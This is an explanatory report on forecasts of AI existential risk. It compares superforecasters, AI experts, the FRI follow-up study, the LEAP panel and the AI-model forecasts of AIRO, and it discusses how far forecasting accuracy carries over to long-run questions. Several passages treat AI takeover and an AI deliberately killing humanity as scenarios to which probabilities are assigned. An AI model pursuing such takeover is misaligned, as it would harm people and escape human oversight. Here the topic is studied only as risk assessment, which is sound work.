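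There is also a mathematical reason why no crux could have moved the sceptics far on average. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that forecast to 1% or above, because then it should already be higher than 0.1%. Halfway through the study, one sceptic guessed that they had a 50% chance of changing their mind within seven years, almost certainly towards a higher forecast. They decided their current forecast must be too low and multiplied it by ten.

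Evaluations published before 2031 can settle the METR question. For a yes, an evaluator has to find all three abilities, in real conditions or a close simulation of them, so evidence of just one is relevant but not enough. A sceptic called James worried that models might pass "only barely", making the answer yes without much danger.

The 5% figure applies to one question at a time. FRI didn't ask how people would react to several surprises together, which might close much more of the gap. It is also unclear how far to trust people's predictions of their own reactions. FRI asked twice about a pair of escalating AI disasters, the second killing at least 100,000 people or doing at least $10 billion of damage. When concerned participants had ten minutes to answer, their median estimate was that this would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. When they had an hour, the median was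 17%, lower than the group's forecast without any disasters. Concerned participants also mostly expected new AI policies to change their forecasts very little, but several lowered their forecasts that spring because politicians had begun to take notice.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the long run. The sceptics gave a median 90% chance that "powerful AI" would exist by 2100, and the concerned gave 88%. FRI defined this as AI that outperforms humans at the cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics' figure is much higher than the 13% chance of AGI by 2070 that superforecasters gave in FRI's other survey, but that question had an earlier date and a different definition. At least among these sceptics, the low extinction figure didn't come from expecting AI to stay weak.

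The two groups disagreed about what happens next. FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, with as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics answering never. In interviews and written comments, sceptics said that AI might take a very long time to master the last few per cent of tasks, as has happened with self-driving cars. They expected AI's physical skills to lag behind its mental ones, and thought that people might decide against using powerful AI widely or find it too expensive.

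At one participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of harms: extinction, the loss of more than half the world's population, and a fall in typical human well-being to below 4 on a 0-to-10 scale. The median country scored about 5.7 at the time.

| When AI causes severe harm | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
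| Not within 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't have to add up to 100%. The last row implies that the sceptics saw a 30% chance of severe harm over a thousand years and the concerned group 40%. These totals are close, but the concerned group thought humanity would be fairly safe if it got through this century, while the sceptics expected most of the danger to come later. Nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, and the agreement may be partly a coincidence.

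The first row matters more for anyone using the sceptics' numbers today. The sceptics put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 0.1%, but the chance of severe harm from AI by then at 7.6%. Much of that 7.6% seems to come from outcomes that people survive. For example, the sceptics gave a 4% chance, double the concerned group's figure, that humans would use AI to make life miserable, such as through a worldwide surveillance state. The two groups differed far more on the chance that AI would deliberately kill everyone, which the concerned group put at 12% and the sceptics at about 0.02%.

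### What counts as good evidence

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining disagreement isn't really about AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was extraordinary to claim that a species which had lasted hundreds of thousands of years would die out within decades, and they pointed to past alarms such as the "population bomb" and the Y2K computer bug. The concerned group thought it was extraordinary to claim that humans would keep living safely beside something much cleverer than themselves, since large mammals had died out on most continents after humans arrived.

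A concerned participant called Teshi gave the clearest account of how this affects the numbers. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people do the same with the things that must go right for it to survive. Five steps to disaster with a 30% chance each give a 0.24% risk of extinction, whereas five steps to safety with an 80% chance each give a 67% risk. Neither list looks unreasonable by itself. Both calculations can be badly wrong if the steps depend on one another, or if there are other routes to the same result.

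The groups also trusted different people. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster from the XPT would put the risk at 5% or more in 2030. For the concerned group, among questions resolving by 2030, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their estimates had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6% and the median sceptic's would not change. This need not be tribal loyalty, because when people whose judgement you respect change their minds, they have probably seen something that would change yours.

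This explanation gives reason to doubt both the claim that AI risk is overhyped and the case for worry. The sceptics hadn't found a specific mistake in the case for worry that the other side would accept as a mistake. They distrusted long theoretical arguments in general, and many failed predictions justify that distrust. But it is a rule of thumb that would have led them to a low estimate whether or not this particular argument was sound. The concerned group's high estimates depend just as heavily on trusting such arguments before there is much evidence to test them.

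### The choice of people and the definition

FRI picked the groups because they disagreed, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% doesn't show how far apart superforecasters and AI experts are in general. The sceptics had also taken part in the XPT, so to some extent FRI was selecting people whom the case for worry had already failed to persuade. Less committed participants might have shifted more. This seriously weakens the study as evidence that argument can't change minds about AI, but it matters less for finding out why committed people disagree.

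Another difficulty is that the definition of existential catastrophe leaves out a future in which AI takes control of the world and most people survive. One participant in the concerned group lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after deciding that a takeover might not lead to extinction. A reader who otherwise shared the group's views commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement that extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, and called the focus on extinction "possibly misleading".

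A broader definition would raise the estimates, but it wouldn't make the two sides agree about this century. FRI also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, which doesn't require it to find and kill the last survivors. The median estimates were 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned.

Several sceptics still described their own estimates as worryingly high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and Blake objected to the suggestion that only the other camp was concerned. Blake thought a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity were both "too damn high", so governments should respond to them in the same way.

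## How the forecasts held up and what forecasters say in 2026

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's short-run questions had resolved. They covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the outcomes with participants' 2022 predictions.

### AI moved faster than either group expected

Four of the questions concerned AI tests. Participants had forecast how well the best language models would do on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). They had also forecast when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which happened in July 2025. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually occurred:

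| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, but they too thought each result would probably not happen. Four questions is also a very small sample, and the first three all depended on the progress of large language models, so those three results come close to being a single surprise.

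Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. Some of their advantage on AI may come from enthusiasm for their own subject.

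Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants failed to beat two simple rules: assuming nothing will change and extending the current trend. Taking the group's median improved accuracy, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule.

FRI also found that the people who did best on these questions held much the same views about 2100 as the others. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

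Participants' accuracy showed no clear link to how much risk they forecast, so it gives little reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%, or the reverse. Sceptics can't dismiss the worried participants as bad forecasters, and the superforecasters' misses on AI don't show that better forecasters fear extinction more. With only 38 questions, though, a weak link could have gone undetected. The accuracy scores also combine AI with unrelated subjects such as hydrogen prices, and someone who thinks only the AI questions matter can still point to the experts' lead on those. But predicting a model's exam results is very different from predicting whether AI will kill everyone.

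### Why short-run skill may not carry over

Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year. One forecaster correctly says 2% every year, and another always says 0%. In a quiet year, the first gets a Brier score of 0.0004 and the second gets a perfect 0. The disaster takes 50 years on average to happen, and there is a 67% chance that the first 20 years will all be quiet. Until it happens, the forecaster who is wrong about the risk has the better record.

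Even if the disaster happens in year 50, the two forecasters' total scores are almost equal, at 0.98 for the first and 1 for the second. A logarithmic score would penalise the second forecaster infinitely for calling the event impossible, but only after it had happened.

Something similar helped the no-change rule in the XPT. FRI attributes the rule's success partly to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not happen. Anyone who gave those events a probability near zero scored well on those questions, whether or not they understood the danger.

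Forecasters may also learn habits that work only over short periods. Someone who spends years forecasting elections and prices will find that things usually change less than the news suggests. That lesson helps with questions that resolve within two years, but it could mislead over eight decades or in a fast-changing field. In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues described existential risk as a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Some skills, such as weighing evidence carefully and avoiding overconfidence, presumably carry over, but nobody has measured how much they help with a question about 2100.

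Good short-run forecasters disagree about AI. Samotsvety, a small group with a strong record in forecasting competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no other catastrophe came before AI capable of one. The XPT's superforecasters gave 2.13% for an AI catastrophe. A takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, so the two figures may conflict less than they seem to, but the different definitions probably don't explain all of a twelvefold difference. FRI's choice of superforecasters probably affected its answer, just as its choice of experts did.

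The next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. After the 2030 questions resolve, FRI will be able to see whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views on extinction from those who forecast well over two.

### More surprises in 2025 and 2026

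In 2025, FRI began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Its members had three more years of evidence than the XPT's participants, but many of them still underestimated AI progress. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who is on the panel, reviewed the misses, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, his forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was also well above average, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

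The panel also underestimated how quickly AI would become able to handle longer tasks. METR measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a human expert, and one of its figures is the length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected this figure to reach 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

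The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than a thousand AI researchers. Their median forecast was that it would take until about 2054 for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. A year later, the median forecast of the experts on FRI's panel was a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, that summer, leading human and AI forecasters had still put the chance of this happening in 2026 at 5%. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field in which methods that work elsewhere seem to fail.

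Some forecasts were accurate. In another survey, described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecasts for a test of AI research tasks were also about right, but those for a hacking test were 20 percentage points too low. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

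That last point matters for extinction because a low estimate of the risk can rest on doubts about what AI will be able to do or about how much its abilities will change the world. Events have seriously weakened the first kind of doubt. The second has held up better, though over a rather short period, and it was the main one that the sceptics in FRI's follow-up study relied on.

The superforecasters seem to have noticed that they underestimated the pace of AI progress. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, FRI asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' mean rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. These increases reflect changed views rather than a change in who responded, and they left the two groups with almost the same expectations.

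### Estimates of the danger

Superforecasters may now expect as much from AI as experts do, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) compares the two groups' level of concern only for a disaster much smaller than extinction. In May and June 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the public 35%. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, the institute's post gives the experts' medians but no figure for superforecasters, so it doesn't show whether their 2022 forecast of 2.13% has changed.

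These are some of the other group estimates:

| Who | When | Event | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, 13 forecasters | 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI, if no catastrophe comes first | 2100 | 25% |
| AI Impacts, 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2050 | 2% |
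| | | | 2100 | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | May–June 2026 | Same | 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | May–June 2026 | Same | 2100 | 10% |
| AIRO, four AI models | September 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 2050 | 6% |
| | | | 2100 | 12.3% |

Most of these estimates are for catastrophe, which both groups in the XPT thought several times more likely than extinction. Comparing them with the superforecasters' 0.38%, which was for extinction, would exaggerate how much opinion has shifted. The comparable figures for AIRO's 12.3% are the 2.13% and 12% that superforecasters and AI experts, respectively, gave for catastrophe in 2022.

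Even FRI's announcement of AIRO gives Dario Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction, though his figure also covers other very bad outcomes. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports a survey in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. Experts can hardly disagree that much about the next few years, so the first group must have had far smaller disasters in mind.

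The XPT's AI experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, while LEAP's experts put it at 5%. These are different groups of people. Those in the XPT had volunteered for months of work on existential risk, while LEAP recruited economists, policy researchers and industry leaders for a panel about AI progress in general. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that experts have become less worried.

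The answer can change far more than that depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that took its main question, with a small addition, from AI Impacts. The AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts had given a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The Harvard audience gave a median of about 50% before hearing the speakers. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in existential risk and AI safety gave 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100.

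Wording also matters among the same researchers. AI Impacts used three versions of its question in 2023, and the medians were 5% or 10% depending on the version, according to its *FAQ*.

LEAP's conditional forecasts avoid the problem of different samples because the same experts considered both slow and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The experts mostly wrote that faster progress would give governments and everyone else less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

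Faster progress may not explain the whole difference between 2% and 10%. Rapid progress might be more likely if governments regulate AI weakly, and weak regulation could itself raise the risk. Alexander gives a similar warning about conditional forecasts in general.

It is also unclear how likely the panel thought each scenario was. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that FRI had asked members to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose "slow" should answer 30% whether they are 99% sure or only 51% sure. The commenter wasn't certain that FRI was wrong to report the answers as probabilities, but the worry seems reasonable. It doesn't affect the experts' overall figure of 5%.

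### Forecasts made by AI

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) in September 2026. It takes the median of forecasts from four leading AI models (FRI, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). Every week, each model searches the web, chooses sources and makes a new forecast with a short rationale (FRI, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The first published forecasts for AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). With only four models, replacing one could noticeably move the median.

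The argument for taking AIRO seriously is that AI now forecasts ordinary events very well. In July 2026, an AI system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) test of forecasting ability. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* says that several others probably had too. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that FRI compared AI, which keeps improving, with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the result, but its objection to the old baseline is fair.

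Even if the models have caught up, they have done so on questions that resolve soon, so their record is no better a guide to 2100 than the superforecasters' was. AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress too, and when FRI tested them about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. AIRO's 12.3% is very close to the XPT experts' 12%, but that may not be independent support, because AI forecasters can find earlier human estimates online.

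### Would earlier AGI close the gap?

In 2022, the superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. If they were badly wrong about that, their low extinction figure may reflect only a mistake about timing. Their answers to FRI's later survey allow a rough test of this.

Those superforecasters had put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, and at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. Call the chance of AGI by 2070 *p*, and the risk if it doesn't arrive by then *r*. The overall risk is then:

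risk = *p* × 1% + (1 − *p*) × *r*

With *p* at 13%, the risk comes to 0.225% if *r* is about 0.11%. Keeping *r* there and raising *p* gives:

| Chance of AGI by 2070 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 13% | 0.23% |
| 40% | 0.47% |
| 60% | 0.64% |
| 80% | 0.82% |
| 100% | 1% |

LEAP gives some idea of which row to use. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this in 2047 if it happened. That implies roughly a 40% chance by 2047. The experts' median year was slightly later, and they gave a 75% chance that it would happen by 2065 if it happened, or about 60% overall. So about 60% by 2070 seems a reasonable guess for the superforecasters, and it would almost triple their extinction figure, to 0.64%.

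Even if they were certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, they would put the risk of extinction at only 1%. The AI experts in the same survey had given 2% in the tournament, and 6% when they assumed AGI by 2070. So mistaken timelines can't explain the whole gap. The groups must also have disagreed about what would happen once AGI existed, as the sceptics and concerned participants did in the follow-up study.

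The arithmetic is crude because it treats group medians as though they belonged to one person, and the median of many people's combined forecasts need not equal a combination of their medians. FRI's two definitions of AGI also differ, as the earlier one was about human labour as a whole. LEAP's definition requires AI to outperform a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. That leaves out plumbing and nursing, so part of the apparent jump from 13% comes from an easier target. Wording can change these forecasts a great deal. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but didn't give the same chance to the full automation of every occupation until 2116.

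The 1% ceiling is also less firm than it looks, because it applies to AGI arriving at any time up to 2070. The same superforecasters might well have given a higher figure for AGI in the 2030s. Forecasters who misjudged how fast AI would improve may also have misjudged how well the world would cope with it.
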